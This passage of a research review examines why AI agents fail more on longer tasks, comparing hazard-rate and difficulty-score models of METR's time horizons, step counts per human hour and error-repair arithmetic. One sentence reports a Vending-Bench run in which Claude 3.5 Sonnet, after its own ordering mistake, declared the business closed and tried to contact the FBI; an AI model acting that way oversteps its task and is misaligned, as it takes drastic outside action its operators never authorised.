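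But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard stays constant within each task. Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes for some agent, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds on 25% of the hard ones and 84% of the easy ones, an average of 55%. On two-hour tasks, the rates are 6% and 71%, an average of 38%. If every task had the same constant hazard, the two-hour average would be 55% squared, or 30%. The average falls more slowly in the mixture because the agent already fails most of the hard tasks at one hour and has few successes left to lose on them.

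METR's tasks are such a mixture, because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. Errors in the human times add to the variation, since a group of tasks labelled as one hour will include some that really take 20 minutes and others that take three hours. Ord noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper that every task could have a constant hazard without the total showing one, but he doesn't return to this in the 2026 post.

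*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves the footnote's claim. Every Weibull curve with k of 1 or less, and every curve of METR's type with β of 1 or less, exactly matches the curve for some mixture of constant-hazard tasks. Zhao also simulated tasks with constant hazards and varying difficulty. A Weibull curve fitted to the results had a k of 0.53, lower than the value of about 0.6 that had convinced Ord.

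A METR curve with a β of 0.8 is compatible with a hazard that falls slightly, stays level or rises steeply during each task, depending on how much the tasks differ. Ord was therefore right to stop using the exponential curve to describe METR's results, but those results don't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it proceeds.

The human figure of 0.37 has the same problem, and it also comes from a curve that pools people of different abilities, whereas METR fits a separate curve for each AI. As Ord noted, pooling strong and weak performers flattens a curve in the same way as pooling easy and hard tasks. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict about 0.4% success at 12 hours, which is eight times as long. They still succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, but pooling could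 also explain some of the difference.

### Length as a difficulty score

Jacob Hilton proposed an explanation in which the agent doesn't have to survive a chain of steps at all. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats each attempt as a contest between the agent and the task. In the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rate chess players and other competitors, each side has a score, and the odds of winning are the ratio of the two scores. If the agent's score is its horizon h and the task's score is its length t, the odds of success are h to t, and

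S(t) = h/(h + t)

This is METR's own formula with β fixed at 1.

Hilton uses length as a proxy for difficulty because a longer task is more likely to contain one especially hard subtask. In his model, each subtask is assigned a random number for its difficulty, and the agent is assigned a set of random numbers of its own. The agent succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. Every number is equally likely to be the highest overall, so the agent's chance of success is its share of all the numbers. If the task's share grows with its length, this gives the formula above.

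On this account, a long task may have only one consequential decision. The attack on MD5 that David Rein described is a good example, since much of the work is finding the right published method and adapting it. Such a task takes people longer because its one hard part is harder, so the extra hours are weak evidence of how many decisions it involves.

Hilton's formula predicts that the slope β should be close to 1 for every model. When he checked METR's fits, the values for AI models ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for a version of GPT-3.5, and most were a little below 1. Errors in the human times would lower the values in this way. METR later found that fitting one slope for all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than fitting a separate slope for each. This supports Hilton's weaker prediction that the models should have similar slopes, but a constant hazard would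 also give every model a curve of the same shape.

The three formulas predict these success rates for an agent at various multiples of its 50% horizon:

| Task length | Ord: constant hazard | Hamilton: Weibull, k = 0.7 | Hilton: difficulty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the horizon | 92% | 85% | 89% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times the horizon | 25% | 32% | 33% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 16% | 20% |
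| 8 times the horizon | 0.4% | 5% | 11% |

At twice the horizon, Ord's and Hilton's predictions are close enough for a few unusual tasks to hide the difference. At eight times the horizon, the agent should succeed about once in 256 attempts according to Ord's formula and about once in nine according to Hilton's. METR has no tasks that long for the strongest agents. When METR compared how well various curves predicted held-out results, the Weibull and most versions of the logistic curve did about equally well.

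The formulas also give different predictions for very reliable performance. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the 99% horizon (the length of task it completes 99% of the time) is about 1 minute 45 seconds under a constant hazard, 73 seconds under Hilton's formula and 17 seconds under a Weibull curve with a k of 0.7. Ord reports an even larger gap between the curves as fitted, with the Weibull giving a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does. METR's January note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

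More tasks would help to choose between the curves, but not between the explanations. Suppose that Ord is right about each task and that the hazard rate varies from task to task. Call a task's hazard rate r, and let the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, so that most tasks are fairly safe and a few are very risky. The average success rate at length t is then

∫ e^(−rt) · h·e^(−rh) dr = h/(h + t)

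with the integral running over all rates from zero upward. This is Hilton's formula exactly. An agent that has to survive many risky steps and an agent that has to beat one hard subtask can have the same success rate at every length, so nobody can tell them apart from the curve, however many tasks METR adds.

Hilton acknowledges that neither model is complete. A constant hazard leaves out agents' ability to recover from small errors, and a contest over the hardest subtask leaves out failures on easier ones. In a reply below the post, Ord found it odd to compare only the highest numbers. He suggested a model in which the agent faces subtasks of varying difficulty one by one, and its chance of success is the product of its chances on each. His own model assumes all the chances are equal, and Hilton's is close to assuming that one is far lower than the rest. Hilton agreed that the best model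 would account for both more subtasks and harder ones, but thought the data were too noisy to fit it.

### Ten decisions or a hundred

Even if the chain explanation is right, we can't work out the number of decisions in a task from success rates alone. Suppose a task has n decisions, the agent gets each one wrong with probability e, and any mistake makes it fail. Its chance of success is (1 − e)^n, which is about 50% both for ten decisions with an error rate of 6.7% and for a hundred decisions with an error rate of 0.69%.

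The reason is easiest to see with logarithms. The logarithm of the success rate is n × ln(1 − e), and when e is small, ln(1 − e) is very nearly −e. So

S ≈ exp(−n × e)

and the success rate depends only on the product of the number of decisions and the error rate. Any pair of numbers whose product is about 0.69 gives a 50% chance of success.

Testing the agent on longer tasks doesn't distinguish the two cases. If the number of decisions grows in proportion to task length, a task twice as long has 20 decisions in one case and 200 in the other, and the agent succeeds 25% of the time in both. The success rates are equal at every other length too. This is also why q, the success rate on each subtask, and m, the length of each subtask, dropped out of Ord's derivation.

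Some decisions can be riskier than others. A task with one decision that has a 40% error rate and 18 that each have a 1% error rate also gives a 50% chance of success. The riskiest of those 19 decisions accounts for about three quarters of the risk, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The same ambiguity affects what a growing time horizon means. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) sets out the usual reasoning, which is that if a task of length n needs n independent steps to succeed, the longest task an agent can do at a given success rate is roughly proportional to one divided by its error rate per step. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. This is correct when length means the number of steps. To get from steps to hours, one also needs the number of decisions the agent makes per hour of human work, d:

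h ≈ 0.69/(d × e)

The horizon doubles if either e or d halves. An agent that writes a script in one action, where its predecessor wrote each line with a separate command, may have fewer chances to fail on the same job without being more reliable at each one. METR's chart of time horizons would show the same improvement in either case. But a fall in e means that agents get through more decisions before failing, while a fall in d means that they get through the same number and each decision covers more human work.

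### Evidence from repeated runs and early failures

Researchers can't separate these explanations using only the average success rate at each task length. METR's repeated runs of the same agent on the same task are one useful kind of extra data.

If the hazard is constant within each task, two separate runs are as likely to both succeed as one run is on a task twice as long with the same risk per minute. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so it also holds for a mixture of them. The task length at which the chance that both runs succeed is 50% should then be half the ordinary horizon. This two-run horizon should be shorter than half if the hazard falls during a task, because most of the risk comes early and halving the length removes less than half of it. It should be longer than half if the hazard rises.

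Zhao applied this test to METR's results. Zhao puts GPT-5's ordinary horizon on METR's enlarged suite at about four hours. A constant hazard would then make its two-run horizon about two hours, but Zhao's estimate implies just under three, which suggests a falling hazard. However, no model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely within the range for a falling hazard. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, also suggests a falling hazard. In it, the horizon at which four runs all succeed was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

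For the five most capable models in METR's original data, Zhao's intervals all indicated a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times. On the larger suite, nine of the ten leading models showed a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none clearly did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. These results are therefore stronger evidence against a falling hazard than for a rising one.

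Zhao's result can be explained by differences between tasks, without a rising hazard, which would suggest that errors compound. The test detects how strongly runs of the same task agree, and Nguyen and Fithian also found strong agreement, with 83% of their sets of runs being all successes or all failures. Runs would agree in this way if each task had an obstacle that an agent either can or can't overcome, which is closer to Hilton's picture than to Ord's. Reading the result as a change in risk during a task requires assuming that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one, and that difficulty varies equally at every length. METR's data can't confirm the first assumption because they never include the same task at two lengths. Nguyen and Fithian did not make the second assumption and let the spread of difficulty vary with human time.

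Another kind of evidence is where in a task the agent fails. If long tasks were harder only because they have more steps, an agent would be no more likely to fail the first subtask of a long task than the first subtask of a short one. But in *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which analysed 23,392 runs by ten models, the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it had completed a single subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones, and DeepSeek V3's share rose from 2% to 11%.

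*Beyond pass@1* attributes these early failures to agents persisting in their mistakes. That could explain why agents don't recover from early mistakes, but not why early mistakes are more common on longer tasks. A simpler explanation is that longer tasks are harder from the beginning, perhaps because their first subtasks are bigger or their instructions are more complicated. These runs failed before reaching the later steps, so the number of later steps did not cause the failures.

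Researchers can separate the effect of more steps from the effect of a higher error rate when they know how many steps a task has. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) used tasks with a known number of dependent steps, n. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, success followed the pattern (1 − e)^n, where e is the error rate per step, so researchers can calculate e from the success rate. The study also reports that the risk of failure at each step rises during a run, so a constant error rate is only an approximation, even on tasks built as chains.

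For tasks like METR's, Zhao recommends scoring agents repeatedly on beginnings of different lengths, such as the first one, two and four hours of an eight-hour job. If agents fail because many steps each carry a similar risk, their success rate should fall steadily as the beginnings get longer. If they fail because of one hard subtask, the rate should drop sharply at that subtask and stay nearly level before and after it. Researchers could also plant a mistake partway through the job and see whether the agent still finishes.

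## How many steps does an agent take for an hour of human work?

Very few studies record both how long people need for a task and how many steps agents take on it. In those that do, the number of steps per human hour varies. David Rein's estimate of 10 to 50 actions on METR's longer tasks works out to roughly one to six steps per human hour, if such a task takes a person eight hours. For work on a computer desktop, the rate is more like 60 to 200.

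The higher figures come from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to the OSWorld benchmark. It has 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim or editing a video, on a full desktop with simulated email, banking and other services. Agents can click, type, and write and run code. Two annotators timed each task, and each reported a range. The human time is the geometric mean of the midpoints of the two ranges. If one annotator chose 10 to 30 minutes and the other 30 to 60, the human time would be 30 minutes. This method is cruder than METR's, and many tasks have identical times. The median human time was about 1.6 hours.

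Dividing each agent's average number of steps by that median gives a rough hourly rate:

| Agent | Steps per task | Tool calls per task | Steps per human hour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several calls per step | 103 | 482 | 64 | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one call per step | 191 | 191 | 119 | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several calls per step | 161 | 597 | 100 | 18.2% |
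| Claude Opus 4.7, one call per step | 318 | 318 | 199 | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5, several calls per step | 95 | 150 | 60 | 13.0% |
| MiniMax M3, one call per step | 327 | 327 | 204 | 4.6% |

A tool call here is a single action, such as a click or a command. When Opus 4.8 could send several calls at once, it took 64 steps per hour of human work instead of 119 on the same tasks, but it made about 300 tool calls, two and a half times as many as before. The count for one model therefore depends on the setting and on whether one counts steps or tool calls.

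### Longer tasks take more steps, but not in proportion

A typical task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. Tasks in the new benchmark take people about 48 times as long, but Opus 4.7 took only about ten times as many steps. The number of steps per minute of human work therefore fell from 15 to between three and four.

The limit of 500 steps per task may explain part of the fall, since the median task would take 1,440 steps at the old rate. But it can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.5 almost never reached the limit and took fewer steps than Opus 4.7. People probably also spend a larger share of a long task reading and thinking, which takes few clicks.

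In the new benchmark, agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer. Of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour, 20.8% took agents 150 steps or fewer on average, compared with none of the tasks that take people over two hours. The share that took 301 to 450 steps rose from 18.9% among the shortest tasks to 42.9% among the longest.

### Why effort follows hours more closely than success does

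Success followed human time less closely. The researchers called a task hard for agents if five models earned less than 30% of the available points on average. By that standard, 76.3% of the tasks over two hours were hard, as were 57.4% of those between half an hour and two hours and 44.4% of those under half an hour. Only 11.1% of the tasks under half an hour were easy, meaning the models averaged more than 70% of the points.

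The last two figures rest on very few tasks. Only one division of the 108 tasks produces all these percentages, which is 38 long tasks, 61 medium ones and nine short ones. Agents therefore found four of the nine short tasks hard and one easy. (The 20.8% in the step comparison is impossible for a group of nine, so that comparison must have grouped the tasks differently.)

*OSWorld 2.0* presents this pattern as a departure from Kwa and colleagues' finding that human time predicts success on software tasks, but the two results conflict less than that suggests. GPT-5.5's success did fall with human time. It completed 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes, 17% of those between 90 and 137 minutes, and none over 163 minutes. Its 50% horizon on this benchmark must be well under 45 minutes, and METR had already found that horizons are far shorter for computer use than for software. An agent with a short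 horizon should fail many tasks that people finish quickly.

Success fell only from 24% to 17% between the first two of those groups. If typical tasks in them take 30 and 110 minutes, METR's formula with a β of 1 predicts a fall to 8%. But the longer group has only 24 tasks, so the difference between 17% and 8% is about two tasks.

An agent's effort probably still follows human working time more closely than its success does, because more receipts to read and more forms to fill in mean more steps, whether or not the agent gets them right. Success can depend on one small part of the task. In one booking task, a pop-up advertisement drifts across the page. A person closes it without thinking and loses almost no time, but an agent that works from screenshots may click where the button was a few seconds earlier and never finish the task.

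The reverse happened in an expense claim that took an agent 493 steps. The agent read the travel policy, found the receipts in an inbox, checked them against bank records and copied an employee number from an old claim. It then ran a script that created three attachments, filled in the form and submitted it. It earned 76% of the points and lost the rest mainly because it gave the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. The run counted as a failure because the benchmark requires the result to pass every check, and tasks have 27 checks on average.

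Many steps also involve no real choice. Waiting made up 13.9% of all the actions that agents took in the benchmark.

### Long runs with few decisions

The number of steps in a game benchmark can be a poor guide to human time. *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) converted 23 Atari games into text so that language models could play them. Its title refers to "100K Frames" and its abstract to 100,000 steps, which are different amounts of play. At 60 frames a second, 100,000 frames last about 28 minutes.

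A player doesn't make a decision on every frame. Game-playing programs usually repeat each action for several frames, which is called frame skipping. *TextAtari* sends the model about five descriptions a second, or one for every 12 frames at normal speed. At that rate, 28 minutes of play would contain about 8,300 decisions, and 100,000 decisions would take about five and a half hours.

A footnote in the paper equates 100,000 steps with about a week of human work. This estimate is based on tasks that take people less than four minutes and on benchmarks with a median of about ten steps. At four minutes for every ten steps, 100,000 steps would take 667 hours, or almost 17 working weeks. To save money, the researchers stopped their own runs at 1,000 steps, or little more than three minutes of play.

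The paper criticises other game benchmarks for letting agents use large, ready-made actions, which it says create "an illusion of long-horizon planning". This is a fair criticism of comparing step counts, but very small actions can create the same illusion. A player who holds a paddle still for a second takes five steps and makes at most one decision.

Counting tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, exaggerates the number of decisions even more. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and lasted five to ten hours. The agent had simple jobs, which were to order stock, set prices and collect the cash. Most of the tokens were repetition, because the agent re-read up to 30,000 tokens of its history at each turn, and a thousand such turns can use 30 million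 tokens.

The one person who tried the task played 67 simulated days in five hours. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 222 days within the message limit, partly because it sometimes just waited for the next day. A later version of the benchmark runs for a simulated year, according to *AutoVend* (2026), but simulated time is no better a guide to how many decisions an agent faces when the agent can skip days.

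A simple decision can still determine how a run ends. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so it could not stock the machine. It eventually declared the business closed and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee it was still paying. The run lasted about 18 simulated days and just over a thousand messages, most of them after the mistake.

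### Why realised steps are a poor measure of a task

The number of steps depends heavily on the agent. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in unfamiliar code, the median run took 33 steps for GPT-6 Astra and 166 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Astra scored 95% as high as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, in about a fifth as many steps. Among runs of the same model, the number of steps had almost no correlation with the score.

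*Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests agents on open scientific problems, likewise found no meaningful link between how many steps an agent took and its success. The agent with the longest running times recorded the fewest steps, partly because harnesses count steps differently.

Agents often take more steps when they fail. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 agents on 557 tasks in simulated phone apps, with a limit of 50 steps. The agents reached that limit in 2,036 runs and succeeded in 0.44% of them. In 83% of those runs, the agent repeated the same action at least three times in a row. The weakest agent, V-Droid, averaged 33 actions per task and completed 10% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 14 and completed 50%. An estimate of task length based on V-Droid's runs would therefore be more than twice as high as one based on Claude Opus 4.7's.

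Giving up early, by contrast, lowers the step count. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 108 tasks across 32 applications. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.3 turns per task and completed 3.7% of the tasks, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 20.2 turns and completed 38.6%.

The researchers also sorted the tasks into three equal groups by the average number of turns across all models. Success was generally lower in the groups with more turns, but there was no clear difference between the medium and long groups, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did better on the long group. The researchers suspect that models were stopping before they had explored enough. If so, the groups are unreliable. A task that needs 40 turns averages only 22 if half the models quit after four, which puts it in the same group as a task that every model finishes in 22.

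Step limits also distort the count, because a run that hits the limit shows only the minimum number of steps the agent would have taken. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 long web tasks, such as comparing products across several shops. With a limit of 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 44.5% of the tasks and hit the limit on 39%. With a limit of 200 steps, it completed 76.5%.

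The extra steps helped only an agent that was still making progress. On 76 of the hardest tasks, Opus 4.6 rose from about 10% to 65%, whereas the small open model Qwen-3.5-9B had completed one task by step 100 and no others by step 200. A time horizon measured on these tasks would therefore depend on the step limit, more for some models than for others.

GPT-5.4 sometimes failed the same web tasks by stopping after a few steps, even though it had written a detailed and correct plan. It also averaged two actions per step, or model call, while Opus 4.6 always took one. In one run, it researched ten surgeons and then pasted its table of results into a spreadsheet in a single action. A low step count can therefore mean that the task is short, that the agent is efficient, or that it gave up.

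### Counting the steps a person needs

A better count sets the number of steps before any agent tries the task. Feng and colleagues had people record how many steps each phone task requires, which comes close to the required steps of an agent that taps and types. The success of all 19 agents fell as this number rose. These are the results for three of the strongest:

| Agent | Up to 5 steps | 6 to 10 steps | 11 or more steps |
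|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 54% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 52% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 53% | 33% |

This relationship is clearer than the one *The Tool Decathlon* found with the number of turns agents actually took. It holds for both strong and weak agents, and an agent can't change which group a task belongs to by quitting or repeating the same steps.

But the number of steps does not explain most of the failures on short tasks. If every reference step carried the same risk of fatal error, and short tasks typically had three steps and medium ones eight, Opus 4.7's 59% completion rate on short tasks would imply a rate of 0.59^(8/3), or about 24%, on medium ones. It completed 54%. Even if every short task had five steps and every medium task only six, the same assumption would predict 53%. Some short tasks must therefore be hard for another reason. One candidate is the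 kind of reasoning they require, since GPT-5.5 completed 58% of the tasks that required arithmetic but only 33% of those that required applying a numerical cut-off.

The sharper fall beyond ten steps could come from the extra steps or from other differences between long and short tasks. Experiments that lengthen a task on purpose can separate these explanations.

Human and agent steps are easiest to compare when both use the same small actions. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) studied people and an agent operating text-based programs through the keyboard. The tasks that take people more operations can broadly be the same ones that take the agent more, even though people and the agent use different mixtures of keys. This similarity would probably disappear if the agent could write a script instead.

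### When steps are more useful than hours

Realised steps are a better guide than human hours to how long someone will wait for an agent. On the *Odysseys* tasks, for example, 100 steps took Opus 4.6 about half an hour. Step counts also show how often a supervisor could intervene between actions. But they are a poor guide to cost. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 took a similar number of steps when they could send several calls at once, but Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task and GPT-5.5 about $25.

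Reference steps are probably better than hours for comparing the length of tasks within one interface, because they leave out time that people spend reading or typing slowly. Human hours are better for comparing agents with different tools, because step counts stop being comparable when the tools change. Hours are also better for estimating how much human work an agent could replace.

Neither measure counts consequential decisions. It is also unclear whether reference steps predict failure better than hours do, because testing this requires both numbers for the same tasks. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) recorded people's times and step counts on web tasks, with and without a deliberate obstacle, and compared agents' steps with those of practised people. With such data, one could compare pairs of tasks that need the same number of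 steps but different amounts of human time, to see which ones agents fail.

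## What happens when only the number of steps is changed?

METR's data can't show whether extra steps cause failures, because its longer tasks differ from its shorter ones in many other ways. Some researchers have therefore built tasks that repeat one easy step any number of times.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). Their task tests only execution. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Because the model is given both the plan, in the form of the words, and all the knowledge it needs, in the dictionary, making the task longer just means adding words.

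### How far a given accuracy goes

With a constant hazard rate and no repairs, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the number of steps, H, at which this chance has fallen to s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success, this gives about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes the achievable task ten times as long, though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

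In practice, models did worse than their accuracy on the first turn implied. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would produce that result, and Qwen3-32B started higher, so it must have become less accurate as it went on.

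Accuracy may have fallen because the model had more text to read at each turn, or because that text contained its own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, which after many wrong sums may be to give another wrong one.

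Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. It is therefore a weakness of some models and settings.

Reasoning also let models add far more numbers in a single turn. The longest list that each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 additions and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. These models are from 2025, and nobody seems to have published the same test on the leading models of 2026.

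### Putting more steps into one turn

An agent that can run code could add all 2,176 numbers with one command. But if the model has to do the additions itself, putting them all in one turn doesn't reliably help. Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many the model did per turn. Qwen3-32B did worse when the additions were spread over many simple turns, while Gemma3-12B did best with either very few additions per turn or very many.

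*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* similarly compared two versions of its tasks, one that gave the model one instruction per turn and one that gave it all the instructions in a single message. As the number of instructions grew, success fell at about the same rate in both versions, though it started lower in the single-message version. Moving the instructions into one step therefore removes few chances for error unless a program carries them out.

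### Keeping the steps equally hard

It is difficult to add steps without also making them harder. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per turn. For each record, the model had to write its position in the sequence, add two numbers and say whether the record's code had appeared before. In 20 runs, it never miscounted the records, and its error rate on the sums stayed fairly steady. But its risk of misjudging whether a code had appeared before rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

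The instruction was the same at every step, but the later steps were harder, so that rise doesn't mean the model got worse at the same job. When a code had first appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed the repeat no more often late in the run than early on. Many of the late mistakes involved codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and repeats that far apart can't occur near the start. The model also wrongly reported new codes as repeats 39 times in the second half and once in the first, perhaps because it had more old codes to confuse them with.

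The running-total task has a milder version of this problem. Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, but they struggled when they had to do both and carry a total forward. Accuracy on each part of a step can therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy on the whole step.

Studies also differ on whether hiding old text helps. Sinha and colleagues found that models lasted longer when they saw only the most recent turns. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found that shortening the history made success fall faster as tasks grew longer. The tasks probably explain the difference. In Sinha and colleagues' task, the model keeps a running total, and the latest total contains everything it needs from earlier turns. In other tasks, the old text includes work that the model still needs.

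### Lengthening more realistic tasks

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks on websites, command lines, databases and simulated robot arms. They rate each task in their benchmark, HORIZON, by its intrinsic horizon, the fewest actions an optimal agent would need. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight actions.

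The researchers lengthened tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts actions that the agent can't skip, such as one or two permission checks in a command-line task. Breadth extension joins separate tasks into one and may add some coordination, such as checking that a stacked cube is still in place before starting on the next object.

In more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, success was stable or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply as tasks got longer. The drop came after very little lengthening on website tasks, and later on command-line and database tasks. The researchers picked website and command-line tasks that GPT-5-mini had already completed in a baseline run. Some of those successes may have been lucky, which would make the later fall look steeper.

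GPT-5-mini succeeded on 93% of the shortest robot tasks, then on 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. If each level had only added another subtask as easy as the first, GPT-5-mini's success rate should have fallen only to 86%, 79% and 74%.

One failed run suggests why the real fall was so much larger. The robot picked up a cube and then tried to grasp a second one with the same gripper while still holding the first. That mistake is impossible in a task with one cube. Combining easy subtasks creates new ways to fail, so the difficulty per action did not stay fixed.

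The agent also had to write the robot's entire plan before the arm moved, so it couldn't notice a dropped cube and try again. Every robot task therefore took one agent step, whatever its length. The number of agent steps would predict no change in success, while the intrinsic horizon at least predicts the direction of the change.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures into seven types:

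- missing a change in the environment
- misunderstanding the instructions
- making a false assumption
- planning badly
- ignoring an earlier constraint that is still in the text
- building on an earlier mistake
- losing information that no longer fits in memory

Bad planning and forgotten constraints were among the main problems. In one run, an agent had to report the total of a cancelled order. It found the correct figure, $365.42, but kept leaving the page to browse video games until it reached the 60-step limit. The labels for failed runs are only roughly reliable, since the researchers compared them with a person's labels on 40 runs.

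In the running-sum task, the model receives the plan, so it can't make planning errors. The experiment therefore shows that extra steps alone can cause failure. But in ordinary work, a longer task usually also needs a longer plan, so a forecast based only on the model's error rate on single steps is too optimistic.

### Allowing for repairs

The formula pⁿ treats every mistake as fatal, but agents can sometimes notice a mistake and fix it. Suppose that the agent makes an error at each step with probability e, and notices and repairs each error with probability r. The chance that a step leaves an unrepaired error is then e(1 − r). An agent that has to finish n steps with no unrepaired errors succeeds with probability

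S = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent makes errors on 5% of steps and repairs none of them, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If it repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.5% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the chance rises to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%.

| Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 14 |
| 50% | 8% | 27 |
| 90% | 61% | 138 |
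| 99% | 95% | 1,386 |

The agents in all four rows average five errors per 100 steps, so their error rate can't be used to predict which of them will succeed.

A time horizon might also grow because an agent repairs more of its errors. If an agent goes from repairing 90% of its errors to repairing 95%, it leaves half as many unrepaired and can complete tasks twice as long, though it makes mistakes as often as before. We can't tell this agent from one that makes half as many mistakes by looking only at the final success rate.

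The formula assumes that repairs take no extra steps and that an unrepaired error doesn't cause others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a more realistic model in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or unrecoverable. An agent can return a contaminated run to the clean state, and its chance of surviving a long run depends mainly on how readily it detects errors and recovers from them.

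Many agents seem to be bad at recovering from mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 2,518 runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from the first one. It also cites repeated runs on *The Tool Decathlon*, in which an agent that had just departed from the usual sequence of tool calls was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it on the next call. These departures were not randomly assigned, so difficult tasks may explain part of the link.

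Serval avoided that problem by planting an error. Partway through the ledger, it raised the model's count of records by ten and let the run continue. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one correctly but never fixed the error, so every later count was wrong and r was zero. When each later message began with the true count, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. The model was small and worked without written reasoning, so stronger agents may well do better.

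Avoiding errors and recovering from them seem to be partly separate skills. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Schweim and Ahmad (2026) tested ten models on chains of tasks with checkable answers. GPT-5 completed the longest chains and recovered from errors most often, but some smaller models recovered well even though they completed only moderately long chains.

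### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues showed how far correction can go under ideal conditions in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of 20 disks takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models that try to write out the whole solution usually fail beyond five or six disks.

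Their system, MAKER, calls a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, separately for every move. Each call includes the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns one move and the new position. The call includes none of the earlier conversation, so old mistakes can't influence the model unless they have changed the position.

The system then checks the answer by voting. It discards replies that are too long or badly formatted, because these often come from confused reasoning. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, and passes the winning position to the next call. If p is the chance that a reply is correct, k is the required lead and all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case, the correct answer wins with probability

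pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

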